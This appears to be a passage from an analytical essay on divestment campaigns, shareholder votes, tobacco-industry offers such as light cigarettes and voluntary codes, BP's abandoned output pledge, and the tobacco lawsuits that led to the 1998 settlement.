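- *D* is the targeted companies' share of the whole stock market's value.
- *S* is the share of all investors' money that refuses to hold them.
- *ρ* is the correlation between the returns of the targeted companies and those of the rest, which equals 1 if the two always move in step.

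The term *S*/(1 − *S*) measures how much more of the targeted shares the remaining investors must hold. If investors with 2 per cent of the money sell, each remaining dollar must hold about 2 per cent more. The last term depends on how well other shares can substitute for the targeted ones. If the two moved in perfect step, an investor could swap one for the other without taking any new risk, and would do so for the slightest discount. The quantity 1 − *ρ*² is the part of the targeted shares' ups and downs that the other shares cannot match, and investors want to be paid only for bearing that part.

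For their main estimate, Berk and van Binsbergen took *M* as 6 per cent. They counted as targeted the American companies that the index provider FTSE leaves out of its socially responsible index, which make up 27 per cent of the market and have a correlation of 0.93 with the rest. About 2 per cent of the money in mutual funds sits in funds with environmental or social aims. The sum is

*6% × 27% × 0.02/0.98 × (1 − 0.93²) = 0.0044%*

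or 0.44 basis points, a basis point being a hundredth of a percentage point. An oil field that earned $80 million a year for ever would be worth $1 billion at a cost of capital of 8 per cent. With the extra 0.44 basis points, it would be worth about $550,000 less. No oil company would abandon a field over that.

They also tried less favourable assumptions:

| | Money that refuses (*S*) | Targeted share of market (*D*) | Correlation (*ρ*) | Rise in cost of capital |
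|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Main estimate** | 2% | 27% | 0.93 | 0.44 basis points |
| **Highest industry estimate of ethical money** | 33% | 27% | 0.93 | 10.6 basis points |
| **Only stocks that no socially conscious fund holds** | 2% | 18% | 0.80 | 0.79 basis points |

Even if investors holding a third of all money refused to invest, the same field would lose only about $13 million of its value. Berk and van Binsbergen estimate that socially conscious investors would need to make up more than 80 per cent of the market to have a significant effect. At 80 per cent, the formula gives a rise of about 0.9 percentage points.

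If a campaign targeted oil alone, fewer companies would have to find new owners, but oil shares are also harder to replace because they follow the oil price. With a market share of 4 per cent and a correlation of 0.7, both invented for illustration, the formula gives a rise of about 0.25 basis points, even less than the main estimate. The size of the rise depends mostly on how much money investors keep out of the shares.

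Berk and van Binsbergen then checked the prediction against share prices. When FTSE adds a company to its socially responsible index or removes one, funds that track the index must buy or sell the company's shares. Between 2002 and 2021, joining the index raised a company's share price by about 0.24 per cent, an effect too small to distinguish from chance. For the $8 share in the example, a price change of that size would change the cost of capital by 2 basis points.

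The formula could understate the effect. It assumes that plenty of investors will buy whatever is cheap, but many funds hold shares in fixed proportions and won't. It also covers only people who sell because they disapprove. If a campaign persuades ordinary investors that governments will soon restrict oil, the price falls because they expect lower profits, and *S* does not measure that fall.

### The days when pledges went viral

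Becht and colleagues set out to test that second possibility. They divide investors into three groups: well-known institutions that make pledges, investors who take notice of them, and investors who don't care. The institutions hold so few shares that their own sales hardly matter. A pledge could move the price only if the much larger group that takes notice also sells, or at least becomes less keen to buy. That requires people to hear about the pledge, so the researchers looked for announcements that went viral on Twitter.

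The study collected about 419,000 tweets on fossil-fuel divestment and 945,000 retweets. It identified 323 days that fell within 30 days after a pledge and were in the top tenth for both the number of tweets and the number of followers they could reach. From the busiest of these, it selected 25 dates between 2014 and 2021, spaced far enough apart that their effects would not overlap. For each date it measured abnormal returns, the difference between a share's actual return and the return expected given the movement of the world stock market.

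Over the three days around each date, the American coal, oil and gas companies on the campaign's target list lost 0.9 per cent on average. Other American fossil-fuel companies lost 0.4 per cent. Heavy emitters in other industries, such as cement makers and airlines, lost 0.2 per cent, although nobody had pledged to sell their shares. Companies with top ratings for managing their climate risks saw almost no change, and on 18 days when hardly anyone tweeted about divestment, there was almost no effect. The target list's losses had not reversed a month later.

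The drop among cement makers and airlines is the most interesting result because sales by divesting funds cannot explain it. Becht and colleagues think investors took the pledges as a sign that governments would act against carbon emissions in general. This is plausible, and it fits the hypothesis better than a pure share-price effect would, because it would mean that investors feared new laws.

The money involved was modest, though. Together, the targeted companies lost about $3.5 billion per date, or $87 billion over all 25 dates. ExxonMobil alone was worth $354 billion at the end of 2017. If every company had lost 0.9 per cent, the total would have been much larger than $3.5 billion, so the 0.9 per cent average must come largely from small companies, and the largest ones probably fell by a much smaller percentage.

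Their best-known case is Ireland. On 26 January 2017 its parliament backed a bill telling the state investment fund to sell its fossil-fuel shares, and on 12 July 2018 it passed the bill into law. The fund owned shares in only 16 of the 40 American companies with the largest reserves, and its stake in Exxon was worth €1.5 million. Yet in the seven days around the first date, those 40 companies lost 3.4 per cent of their market value, about $31 billion, and in the seven days around the second they lost 4.1 per cent, about $21 billion.

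A drop in the oil price is a simpler explanation for the second of those falls. On 11 July 2018, the day before the Irish vote, Brent crude fell by about 7 per cent after Libya said it would reopen its export terminals. Becht and colleagues compare each share with the world stock market, which removes the effect of a general slump but not of a fall in oil. If other viral days also came when oil was cheap or falling, the same problem would affect the averages. Airlines gain from cheap fuel, so the oil price would not easily explain their losses, and part of the result may hold. Also controlling for the oil price would settle much of this.

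### Selling or staying to vote

Some critics think that an investor who sells gives up an owner's only real power, the vote. Berk and van Binsbergen note that the buyer probably cares less about the climate than the seller did. They would rather concerned investors bought shares and used them to elect directors, or put money into clean projects that nobody else would fund. Bill Gates said in 2019 that divestment "probably has reduced about zero tonnes of emissions".

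Shareholders have won some notable votes. In May 2021 a small hedge fund called Engine No. 1, which owned about 0.02 per cent of ExxonMobil, won three seats on its board with the support of BlackRock and other large shareholders. The same month, 61 per cent of the votes at Chevron's annual meeting backed a non-binding proposal that the company substantially cut the emissions from the fuels it sells, which would be hard to do without selling less oil and gas. Chevron responded with a target for emissions per unit of energy, which it can meet while selling more. Exxon later bought Pioneer, a large American shale producer, for about $60 billion while the new directors were on its board.

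Voting therefore looks like a better way to win conduct demands than volume demands, since a real cut in production would reduce the returns of the shareholders who stay. An industry association of American oil producers also seems to prefer critics who keep their shares. It paid consultants to estimate what divestment would cost universities, and its website recommended engagement instead. Becht and colleagues note that the Irish fund combined divestment with some engagement, since the firm that handled its voting kept pressing oil companies on behalf of the fund and other clients.

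Hartzmark and Shue (2026), in *Counterproductive Sustainable Investing*, raise the different objection that a higher cost of capital could make polluters worse. They divided companies into five groups by emissions relative to output. The average company in the dirtiest group emitted 261 times as much as the average in the cleanest. When raising money became harder, the dirtiest companies emitted more per unit of output, while the cleanest hardly changed.

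Hartzmark and Shue argue that borrowing costs affect emissions because a cleaner cement plant costs a lot now and pays off slowly, while an old one brings in cash at once. A company that can borrow cheaply can afford to wait, and one that is short of money runs the old plant harder. Martin Marietta, an American building-materials company, cut its emissions from 0.84 to 0.77 tonnes of carbon per tonne of cement between 2016 and 2019, after expensive investment. They calculate that returning to its 2016 methods would raise its emissions by about a million tonnes a year.

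One test of whether the cost of raising money, rather than poor business performance, explained changes in pollution used shifts in investors' appetite for dividends. When investors want dividends more, companies that pay high ones can raise money more cheaply, regardless of how their operations are doing. The dirtiest companies became cleaner when their financing became cheaper in this way.

Hartzmark and Shue's finding and Berk and van Binsbergen's can't both be strong reasons against divestment today, because if divestment barely changes a company's cost of capital, it has little effect on pollution in either direction. According to The Evidence-Based Investor, Hartzmark and Shue's figures imply that a dirty company emits 6.2 more tonnes per million dollars of sales for each percentage point added to its cost of capital. If divestment adds only 0.0044 of a point, the increase is about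 0.03 tonnes, compared with the roughly 1,000 tonnes that a company such as Martin Marietta already emits per million dollars of sales.

Some evidence suggests that the cost of capital has moved by much more than Berk and van Binsbergen estimate. An earlier version of Hartzmark and Shue's paper cites a study of managers' remarks on calls with investors, which found that managers of high-emitting companies thought their cost of capital had risen by 2.6 percentage points relative to that of clean companies between 2016 and 2021. That is nearly 600 times Berk and van Binsbergen's estimate. Managers could be wrong about their own financing, or they may have had carbon taxes and falling demand in mind as well as ethical investors. But managers decide which projects go ahead, and if they believe that capital has become more expensive, they will approve fewer.

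The objection about dirtier production matters less to a movement that wants less oil. Hartzmark and Shue measure the emissions from a company's own operations and the energy it buys. They leave out the petrol its customers burn, which accounts for most of the carbon in an oil company's business. In the earlier version of their paper, they accept that a large enough rise in the cost of capital would drive dirty companies out of business. They also cite research showing that oil companies in financial trouble drill their existing wells sooner, at the expense of later returns. A moderately successful campaign might therefore bring some oil to market earlier while discouraging new fields.

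### Stigma

When the campaign was about a year old, Ansar, Caldecott and Tilbury did not expect share sales to hurt oil companies much, because they thought universities and public pension funds owned too little of the industry. They considered stigma the larger threat. Banks might charge the industry more for loans, good graduates might work elsewhere, and politicians might find it easier to vote for restrictions. The three also reviewed earlier campaigns, including those over tobacco and South African apartheid, and reported that restrictive laws had followed in almost every case.

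Trouvé and Naef summarise an account of divestment in which religious organisations sell their shares first, followed by universities, public investors and then the wider market. With fossil fuels, the first three steps have largely happened, but share ownership suggests that the wider market has not followed. Divestment may have added to the tobacco industry's bad reputation, but it did not create it. The Surgeon General's report came out in 1964, and Congress banned cigarette advertising on television long before Harvard sold its shares.

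Bank lending to coal companies offers the strongest evidence that private pressure can reduce output. Companies that can't easily sell shares depend on loans, and there are far fewer banks than shareholders, so it matters more when some banks refuse. Green and Vallee (2023) studied banks that had promised to stop financing coal in *Can Finance Save the World?*. Companies that had relied on those banks borrowed less than others and were more likely to close coal plants. This counts against the hypothesis, since no law required the banks to leave. However, coal was already losing customers to cheap gas, and a bank may drop coal because it expects regulation to make the loans risky.

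Evidence about recruits is thin. The number of American students taking petroleum engineering fell by about three-quarters in the decade after 2014, but the oil price collapsed that year and companies were hiring fewer engineers. The decline could therefore reflect worries about the climate, about finding work, or both.

Becht and colleagues compared pledges to divest with governments' later promises to cut net emissions to zero. Countries that had made such a promise by the end of 2021 had more divesting institutions than countries that hadn't. In the United States, viral pledges became common from 2014, and states, cities and companies began making net-zero promises in 2017. Becht and colleagues do not claim to have proved that the pledges led to the promises, and public concern about the climate would produce both.

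Ireland went furthest in 2021, three years after its divestment law, when it passed a climate law that committed it to stop issuing licences for new oil and gas exploration. That was a volume restriction, but Ireland gave up little because it produces hardly any oil and only a modest amount of gas. Australia, one of the world's largest coal exporters, was the only country Becht and colleagues examined separately where viral pledges did not lower fossil-fuel share prices. They suggest that investors there expected the industry's lobby to keep the government on its side, though they warn that the sample is small.

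## Safer products, pledges and other offers short of selling less

Boycotts and share sales rarely made it expensive for cigarette and oil companies to refuse demands to sell less, but the companies still made many other offers. They promised research, redesigned their products, wrote rules for their own advertising and set targets decades ahead. Some of these offers cost a lot of money. For a movement that wants a company to sell less, the important question is whether an offer reduced sales or output.

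Cigarette makers mostly set the terms of their own offers, which they made to smokers and politicians. Mercy For Animals, an animal-welfare group that studied the anti-smoking movement for lessons, concluded that the movement and the companies hardly dealt with each other directly before the 1998 settlement.

### A promise to investigate

In 1953 researchers showed that tobacco tar painted on the backs of mice could cause cancer. On 4 January 1954 the American cigarette makers replied with a full-page advertisement, "A Frank Statement to Cigarette Smokers", in 448 newspapers that reached about 43 million people. According to a note titled *Jan. 4, 1954*, in an online archive of the industry's documents, the sponsors included 14 companies and trade associations. They said they believed their products were not injurious to health, and they set up a Tobacco Industry Research Committee to fund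 studies of the question.

The committee's scientific chairman, Clarence Cook Little, testified in 1960 that it had not studied tobacco smoke, because nobody had proved that smoke caused cancer. In a 1989 survey, only one in six of the scientists it funded said their work had anything to do with the effects of smoking on health. The historian Brandt (2012) argues in *Inventing Conflicts of Interest* that the industry used such funding to manufacture a scientific controversy and hold off regulation.

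In 1954 George Weissman, a vice-president of Philip Morris, even said that if the company had any idea it was selling something harmful, "we would stop business tomorrow", and another vice-president said much the same in 1972. But the companies decided for themselves whether harm had been proved. Claude Teague, a chemist at R. J. Reynolds, reviewed 78 papers in 1953 and concluded that the clinical studies tended to confirm a link between heavy smoking and lung cancer. In 1990 Reynolds was still telling a school principal that scientists did not know what caused the diseases. DuPont's promise about CFCs had the same weakness, but the company eventually had to respond to a scientific panel that it did not control.

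U.S. cigarette sales dipped during the cancer scare of 1953 and 1954 and then recovered. Consumption per adult peaked at 4,345 cigarettes a year in 1963, according to AJMC's *Surgeon General's Smoking and Health Turns 50*. Total sales kept growing with the population until 1981, when they reached 636.5 billion cigarettes, according to Myers (2023), in *FTC Report Shows U.S. Cigarette Sales Fell to Under 200 Billion*. The reassurance probably helped sales grow, though nobody can tell by how much.

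### Filters and "light" cigarettes

Public-health officials asked for the industry's next offer, cigarettes with less tar. They reasoned that many smokers could not quit and that, if tar caused cancer, a cigarette with less tar should cause less of it. Manufacturers added filters in the 1950s and then introduced brands called "Light" and "Ultra-Light". By 1997 the average American cigarette gave 12.0 milligrams of tar in the official test, down from 21.6 in 1968.

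The test machine took a 35-millilitre puff lasting two seconds, once a minute, until the cigarette had burned down to a set length. According to the National Cancer Institute's *Smoking and Tobacco Control Monograph No. 13* (2001), manufacturers had learned that smokers gave up brands that really delivered less nicotine, so they designed cigarettes that would score low on the machine and still satisfy a smoker. They punched tiny holes in the paper around the filter, which let in air that diluted the smoke. The machine left these holes uncovered, but smokers often covered them with their lips or fingers, and also took bigger and more frequent puffs.

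Cigarettes deliver tar and nicotine in a fairly fixed ratio, about 14 to 1 in American brands. Suppose a regular brand delivers 14 milligrams of tar and 1 milligram of nicotine in machine tests, and a light brand delivers half as much of each. A smoker who needs 1 milligram of nicotine will draw on the light cigarette until it provides that much, and will take in the full 14 milligrams of tar.

Compensation is not always complete. *Smoking cigarettes of low nicotine yield does not reduce nicotine intake*, a study of Japanese men, compared smokers of the weakest brands with smokers of the strongest. Based on the yields printed on the packets, the first group should have taken in one-eleventh as much nicotine as the second, but their urine contained more than half as much cotinine, a substance the body makes from nicotine. However, the National Cancer Institute concluded that compensation appeared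 to be complete among people who had chosen to switch brands.

Some studies did find less lung cancer among people who smoked filtered or low-tar brands. The National Cancer Institute gave two explanations. People who choose light brands worry more about their health and are more likely to quit later. Smokers who switched to low-tar brands also smoked more cigarettes a day, so a study that matches smokers by cigarettes per day may be comparing moderate smokers who switched with heavy smokers who did not. The national figures showed no benefit. The American Cancer Society followed two large groups, one from 1959 and one from 1982. Smokers in the second group used cigarettes with much lower tar ratings but had a higher risk of lung cancer, even after adjustment for how much and how long they had smoked.

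The companies aimed the light brands at smokers who were thinking of quitting, which probably raised sales. They also knew something of the deception. A 1975 Philip Morris memo comparing how people smoked Marlboro and Marlboro Lights found that they got the same tar and nicotine from both.

A redesign that would have cut sales was available. Instead of diluting the smoke, a manufacturer can take most of the nicotine out of the tobacco, so that smokers cannot compensate by smoking harder. *A review of the evidence on cigarettes with reduced addictiveness potential* describes a six-week trial in which people given the lowest-nicotine cigarettes ended up smoking 25 to 40 per cent fewer a day than those given normal ones. Philip Morris test-marketed cigarettes with almost no nicotine around 1989 and withdrew them when few people bought them. The industry accepted design changes that did not reduce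 its sales, which fits the hypothesis. However, the officials who asked for less tar did not know how easily the companies could meet the tar target without making cigarettes safer.

### Codes and programmes for the young

In January 1964, days after the Surgeon General's report, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which polices American advertising, proposed compulsory health warnings. By April the cigarette companies had a voluntary advertising code that barred advertisements aimed at people under 21. Robert Meyner, a former governor of New Jersey, could fine violators up to $100,000. Lorillard left the code in 1966 and American Tobacco in 1967, and cigarette sales kept rising.

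Companies used the same method abroad, usually when a law was expected. In India the industry's trade body promoted its own code before the Health Ministry introduced a 1994 bill to ban advertising. The country's Advertising Standards Council then proposed rules, which the industry rejected because they forbade celebrity testimonials and models holding cigarettes, according to *Tobacco industry thwarts ad ban legislation in India in the 1990s*. In Lebanon in 2000, people planning the industry's response to a proposed ban listed the marketing practices they might give up voluntarily. *The tobacco industry’s thwarting of marketing restrictions and health warnings in Lebanon* quotes them as hoping to "put the matter to bed" for years.

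A 1989 planning document written for a large British tobacco company is more direct evidence of motive. *Why addressing conflicts of interest is essential to progress* cites it to show that companies knew voluntary agreements did not work and used them to avoid binding rules and gain access to governments.

The industry also paid for programmes to discourage children from smoking. In 2003, American companies spent $72.9 million on such advertising, by the FTC's count, and $15.15 billion on advertising and promoting cigarettes (CSP Daily News, *New Record Cigarette Promotion*). That is about half a cent on prevention for every dollar of ordinary marketing. Researchers who evaluated the programmes found that they had no effect or increased smoking among the young. One campaign, supposedly meant for parents, ran in states that were considering limits on marketing to children, and its real audience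 was the politicians, according to *Harmful Marketing*.

These episodes weaken the idea that firms readily agree to demands about their conduct. The companies nominally agreed, but they kept control of the wording and enforcement, and resisted when an outside body wanted stricter rules. Stricter rules, like INFACT's demands, would have left them with fewer future smokers. Laws and settlements later imposed actual limits on advertising.

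### Heated tobacco

The recent move to other nicotine products is harder to dismiss. A heated-tobacco device warms a stick of tobacco without burning it. Philip Morris International, which sells Marlboro outside the United States, launched its IQOS device in Japan in 2014. *Heated tobacco products for smoking cessation and reducing smoking prevalence*, a review of the trials, found moderately good evidence that smokers who switched took in less of some poisons than those who kept smoking, but more than those who gave up tobacco. Tobacco companies funded all 11 trials, and none tested whether heated tobacco helps people quit smoking.

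Japanese cigarette sales fell from 195.3 billion in 2011 to 182.3 billion in 2015, and then to 120.9 billion in 2019, according to *What Is Accounting for the Rapid Decline in Cigarette Sales in Japan?*. If the earlier rate of decline had continued, sales would have been about 170 billion in 2019. Instead, people bought about 49 billion fewer cigarettes than that, along with 37 billion heated sticks. A tax rise in 2018 may explain part of the gap, but such a sharp acceleration in the decline, just as IQOS spread, is good evidence that heated tobacco replaced many cigarettes.

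The number of people who smoke changed much less. Odani and Tabuchi (2026), in *Trends and transition dynamics of heated tobacco product use in Japan, 2015–2025*, used a yearly internet survey of adults under 70. Adding up their groups gives this picture:

| Share of adults aged 18 to 69 who used, in the past 30 days | 2015 | 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| **Cigarettes only** | 19.9% | 10.9% |
| **Cigarettes and heated tobacco** | 0.1% | 8.4% |
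| **Heated tobacco only** | 0.0% | 6.5% |
| **Any cigarettes** | 20.0% | 19.3% |
| **Either product** | 20.0% | 25.8% |

About as many people smoked at least occasionally in 2025 as in 2015, and many of them apparently smoked fewer cigarettes because they also used heated tobacco. The survey is noisy (the cigarettes-only share jumped by six points in 2020 and fell back the next year), and it counts anyone who smoked even one cigarette in a month as a smoker. Still, Odani and Tabuchi found that since 2018 heated tobacco has increasingly gained users among people who had been using neither product. Most of these people had smoked or tried heated tobacco before, and some may have been smokers who had quit.

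Philip Morris International said it wanted more than half its revenue to come from smoke-free products by 2025, and the share reached about 39 per cent in 2024. Its worldwide cigarette shipments fell from about 847 billion in 2015 to about 617 billion in 2024, a much steeper drop than any company has made at a movement's request. This is the best candidate in the tobacco record for a company cutting its core product before a law required it to.

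I don't think Philip Morris International's move to IQOS in Japan counts as a concession. The company earned more on a heated stick than on a cigarette, partly because Japan taxed heated tobacco less. Japan also treats nicotine vapes as medicines and had approved none, which kept out the obvious competitor. And Philip Morris International had only about a quarter of the Japanese cigarette market, against about 60 per cent for Japan Tobacco, so many of the smokers it moved to IQOS had been buying a rival's cigarettes. Altria is much weaker in pouches than in cigarettes, so it stands to lose customers to rivals when smokers switch to pouches. Japan shows that a substitute can quickly reduce sales of the core product when the firm selling the substitute gains by it, and that governments can use tax and regulation to make the switch profitable for the firm.

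According to the FTC's *2022 Cigarette Report*, American companies spent $8.01 billion on cigarette marketing in 2022, only slightly less than the year before, although sales fell by 8.8 per cent to 173.5 billion cigarettes. Spending per pack therefore rose from about 85 cents to 92 cents. Counter Tobacco's *2022 FTC Marketing Expenditure Reports Show the Tobacco Industry’s Continued Focus* reports that sales of nicotine pouches and lozenges more than doubled in two years, to $1.06 billion. That is about a twentieth of what Altria alone takes in from cigarettes and cigars.

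### BP's promised cut

In 2020 several European oil companies promised to reach "net zero" by 2050, meaning that they would remove or offset as much carbon dioxide as they still emitted. Most of these promises did not limit how much oil the companies would pump, but BP's did. In August it said that by 2030 it would produce 40 per cent less oil and gas than in 2019 and raise its low-carbon investment tenfold, to about $5 billion a year. No other large oil company promised as large a cut in production.

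The plan left out BP's share of the output of Rosneft, the Russian state oil company, in which it owned nearly a fifth. It also let BP reach the target partly by selling fields, which buyers usually keep pumping. Even so, a major oil company had promised to produce less with no law requiring it. BP dropped the promise in two steps. It produced about 2.6 million barrels a day in 2019. This figure and those below count gas as the amount of oil with the same energy content.

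| Announcement | Planned output in 2030 | Average oil price | BP's underlying profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| **August 2020** | about 1.5 | $42 (2020) | loss of $5.7 billion (2020) |
| **February 2023** | about 2.0 | $101 (2022) | $27.7 billion (2022) |
| **February 2025** | 2.3 to 2.5 | $81 (2024) | $8.9 billion (2024) |

In 2025 BP also raised its planned spending on oil and gas to about $10 billion a year and cut planned low-carbon spending by more than $5 billion a year, to between $1.5 billion and $2 billion. It produced about 2.2 million barrels a day in 2021 and nearly 2.4 million in 2024. Output did fall after 2019, but BP had agreed to sell its Alaskan business before it made the pledge, and it cut investment during the pandemic, as its rivals did. I can't clearly attribute much of the fall to the pledge.

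BP's promise became more expensive to keep as the oil price it expected rose. Producing 1.5 million barrels a day instead of 2.6 million would mean about 400 million fewer barrels a year. At the round total cost of $40 a barrel used earlier, BP would make $15 a barrel at $55, the long-run price it assumed in mid-2020, and $30 at $70, the price it was planning on by early 2023. Keeping the promise would then cost about $12 billion a year instead of $6 billion. These sums ignore tax and treat all the gas as oil, but the doubling does not depend on that.

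High prices explain the 2023 retreat well but the 2025 one less well, because by then BP's profit had dropped by two-thirds. Its shares had lagged behind those of Exxon and Chevron, its low-carbon businesses earned little, and the hedge fund Elliott Management had bought a stake of nearly 5 per cent and wanted changes. An investment manager quoted in The Daily Climate's *Oil companies pull back from green energy as fossil fuel profits rise* said the market was "sending a very clear signal" that energy companies should stick to what they do best. Investors punished BP for planning to drill less, whereas the divestment campaign had hoped they would punish companies for drilling.

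In February 2021 Shell said that its oil production had peaked in 2019 and would fall by 1 or 2 per cent a year. In June 2023 it announced that it would instead hold output steady at about 1.4 million barrels a day until 2030, since it had already made the planned cut. Shell had made the cut largely by selling fields, so it did little to reduce emissions. ConocoPhillips, for example, bought Shell's Texas shale business for $9.5 billion in 2021 and kept operating it.

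Denmark's state-controlled energy company, then called DONG, made the most complete change. It sold all its oil and gas fields in 2017, renamed itself Ørsted and became the world's largest builder of offshore wind farms. But the chemicals group Ineos bought the fields and kept producing oil and gas from them. The wind farms also depended on government subsidies.

Advertising changed in the same direction as investment. *Toxic Accounts*, by the Medical Society Consortium on Climate and Health, describes how campaigns between 2020 and 2024 moved from presenting oil companies as part of the solution to telling people they could not live without oil.

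### Exxon's new directors

Many campaigners took the fund Engine No. 1's victory in the 2021 vote for ExxonMobil's board as proof that shareholders could change an oil company's direction. The fund's case to other shareholders was partly financial. Exxon had lost $22.4 billion in 2020, its worst year in decades, and the fund argued that the company had spent too much on projects with poor returns, had too few directors who knew the energy business, and was not preparing for a world that used less oil. The fund did not ask for a fixed cut in output.

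In March 2021, before the vote, Exxon said it would hold output at about 3.7 million barrels a day until 2025. By 2024 it was producing 4.3 million, mainly because it had bought Pioneer, and at the end of that year it announced plans for 5.4 million by 2030. Its planned annual investment rose from $20–25 billion to $28–33 billion. Buying Pioneer transferred production from one owner to another, but the later plan includes a good deal of new drilling.

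Judging by output, the vote changed who sat on the board but not the business. The new directors may have prevented something worse, but nobody outside the boardroom can know. In January 2025 Engine No. 1 itself partnered with Chevron to build gas-fired power stations for data centres.

### Banks and investors leave their alliances

Some campaigners hoped to overcome competition between lenders by getting many of them to act together. The Net-Zero Banking Alliance began in 2021, and its members promised to align their lending with net-zero emissions by 2050. Each bank set its own targets, and the alliance could only complain if a member missed them. The six largest American banks left between December 2024 and January 2025, just before Donald Trump returned to office, and the remaining members voted to close the alliance in October 2025. BlackRock left a similar group for asset managers in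 January 2025, and that group suspended its work within days. Investors for Paris Compliance, a Canadian group that pressed companies on their climate promises, has also closed.

The American banks had legal reasons to leave. Republican officials argued that lenders who agreed among themselves to avoid fossil fuels were breaking antitrust law, and in November 2024 Texas and ten other states sued BlackRock, Vanguard and State Street over their coal holdings. In Luders's terms, these officials had raised the cost of keeping a concession. Under the hypothesis, the law is what finally makes firms give way, but here legal threats helped undo a voluntary promise.

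The alliances' closure does not cancel individual banks' policies, and a bank that keeps a policy against coal, like those Green and Vallee studied, still affects its borrowers.

### What investors did to drilling budgets

The think tank Carbon Tracker argues that critics of climate investing should look at fossil fuel companies' capital spending, because companies can only pump what they have paid to develop. It accepts that shareholder resolutions seldom passed and that companies went on producing. In its account, though, campaigns and analysts made investors doubt that demand would keep growing, so investors stopped rewarding companies for adding reserves and asked for dividends and share buybacks. It quotes a 2023 Goldman Sachs estimate that the industry's "resource life" had fallen from more than 50 years in 2014 to about 23, partly because of worries about future demand and stranded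 assets (reserves that nobody will want).

Resource life is the oil a company could develop divided by what it produces in a year. Goldman evidently counted much more than proven reserves. The ratio can fall because companies pump faster or because they find less. World oil production rose by about 14 per cent between 2014 and 2025, which alone would cut a resource life of 50 years only to about 44. Most of the drop must come from a smaller stock of oil to develop, as Carbon Tracker says.

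Exxon also invested less at a similar oil price. In 2013, when oil averaged $109 a barrel, it spent $42.5 billion on capital projects and exploration. In 2022, when oil averaged $101, it spent $22.7 billion and paid shareholders about $30 billion. Prices that high usually bring a drilling boom. The International Energy Agency estimates that worldwide investment in oil and gas production fell from about $780 billion in 2014 to about $570 billion in 2025.

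Most of that decline came right after the oil price collapsed in late 2014, and cheaper drilling also gave companies more oil for each dollar. The lower budgets of 2022 are better evidence for Carbon Tracker, because the price had recovered by then. But investors had another reason to be cautious, because American shale companies had spent the 2010s drilling at a loss and the shareholders who had paid for it wanted their money back. Carbon Tracker mentions this too, and claims only that investors' changing expectations are "at least partly" the explanation. It also has an interest in the result, since it counts its own research among the causes.

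Looking at which projects lost funding would help separate the two motives. Investors who feared falling demand should have cut most from fields that take decades to pay back, while investors angry about waste should have cut most from whoever had wasted the most. BP's experience points towards anger at waste, because investors with serious doubts about oil demand would hardly have pushed it to drill more. I suspect the climate argument explains a modest share of the restraint.

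Investing less may also benefit the companies because, as with cigarettes, prices rise when every producer holds back. The companies cannot legally agree to do this, but shareholders who own stakes in several of them can ask each one for it. This restraint is the closest the oil industry has come to a voluntary limit on volume, and it lasted as long as it was profitable. World output still rose, because state-owned companies and the surviving shale producers more than made up the difference.

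### What made an offer last

Offers that permanently changed a firm's sales differed in four ways from those the firm could take back. The firm could not withdraw the offer on its own, outsiders could check whether the firm was keeping it, the offer reduced sales of the product in question, and the firm kept to it even when selling more would have been more profitable. DuPont's exit from CFCs and McDonald's promise on eggs, described earlier, are useful comparisons.

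| Offer | Binding | Outsiders could check it | Cost sales | Kept when dropping it would have paid |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Tobacco research fund, 1954** | No | No | No | Dropping it would not have paid |
| **Light cigarettes** | No | Only with a misleading test | No | Dropping them would not have paid |
| **American advertising code, 1964** | Fines, but firms could leave | Partly | No sign of it | Two firms left |
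| **BP's output cut** | No | Yes | Planned | No |
| **McDonald's cage-free eggs** | Only in some states | Yes | No | Yes |
| **DuPont's exit from CFCs** | Treaty | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Only DuPont's exit has all four. CFC prices rose steeply in the 1990s as supplies ran down, and smugglers made fortunes. But DuPont could not reverse its exit, because by then the treaty required the phase-out it had promised voluntarily.

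McDonald's promise on eggs is an awkward case, because the company kept it though hardly anything forced it to. The promise cost little, and campaigners could ask each year what share of the eggs was cage-free. This suggests that a low-cost promise can survive without a law. BP's promise was just as easy to check, because the company publishes its output every quarter, but that did not save it. BP's largest shareholders mostly approved of what it had done.

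An offer may last for decades because it costs the company nothing. The cigarette makers kept their research fund going until the 1998 settlement closed it, and they sold light cigarettes for even longer. A promise's survival is a good sign only once the promise has become expensive to keep, and outsiders usually can't see that until prices move. But they can find out at the start who would have to agree before the company could go back on its promise. BP's board could drop its output target alone, and an AI developer can rewrite its own safety framework, but DuPont would have needed the agreement of the governments that had signed the Montreal Protocol.

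## How state lawsuits made the cigarette makers settle

Cigarette makers could drop their voluntary promises, as two companies did when they left the 1964 advertising code. In November 1998 the four largest signed a binding agreement with 46 American states to pay about $206 billion over its first 25 years, take down their billboards and open their internal files. They had not lost any of the states' lawsuits when they signed and had never paid damages to a smoker.

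### Why smokers kept losing

Smokers began suing in 1954, soon after the first alarming cancer studies, and filed more than 100 cases over the next few years. *Wealth Creation and Destruction from Brooke Group's Tobacco Litigation Strategy* (Dahiya and Yermack, 1999) describes how the companies fought every claim regardless of cost. They questioned smokers at length about their habits and medical histories, called numerous expert witnesses and made every possible appeal. A smoker's lawyer usually paid the expenses upfront in return for a share of any winnings, so most of these cases ended when the money ran out. A lawyer for R. J. Reynolds said the company won "not by spending all of Reynolds' money" but by making the other side spend all of theirs.

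Smokers who could afford to continue their lawsuits faced a defence called assumption of risk, under which people who knowingly accept a danger cannot make someone else pay for the harm. Quinn (2012), in *Does Mass Product Tort Litigation Facilitate or Hinder Social Legislative Reform?*, notes that the companies also maintained that cigarettes were harmless and that nobody could have foreseen the illnesses. These arguments don't fit together well, but the companies could defeat a claim if any one of them succeeded.

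The health warning that Congress required on cigarette packets in 1965 made the defence stronger, since later smokers had seen it. Courts also held that the federal labelling law pre-empted some state-law claims, so smokers could not argue that the company should have warned them more clearly.

Rose Cipollone began smoking in 1942, at the age of 16, and died of lung cancer in 1984. Burtka recounts in *Taking on Big Tobacco* that in 1988 a New Jersey jury awarded her husband $400,000 because Liggett had failed to warn her before 1966 and had advertised its cigarettes as safe. No smoker's case had won at trial before. An appeals court overturned the award, and after eight years of litigation the plaintiffs ran out of money and gave up.

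Their case still helped later plaintiffs. In 1992 the Supreme Court decided that the warning labels did not protect a company that had concealed or misrepresented what it knew. The ruling made evidence of concealment much more valuable, and some of that evidence arrived by mail in 1994.

In April 1994 the heads of seven tobacco companies swore before a congressional committee that they did not believe nicotine was addictive. The same year, Stanton Glantz, a professor at the University of California, San Francisco, received an unsolicited box of internal papers from Brown & Williamson. A paralegal at a law firm working for the company had taken them. The papers showed that the company's executives had known for decades that nicotine was addictive and that cigarettes caused disease.

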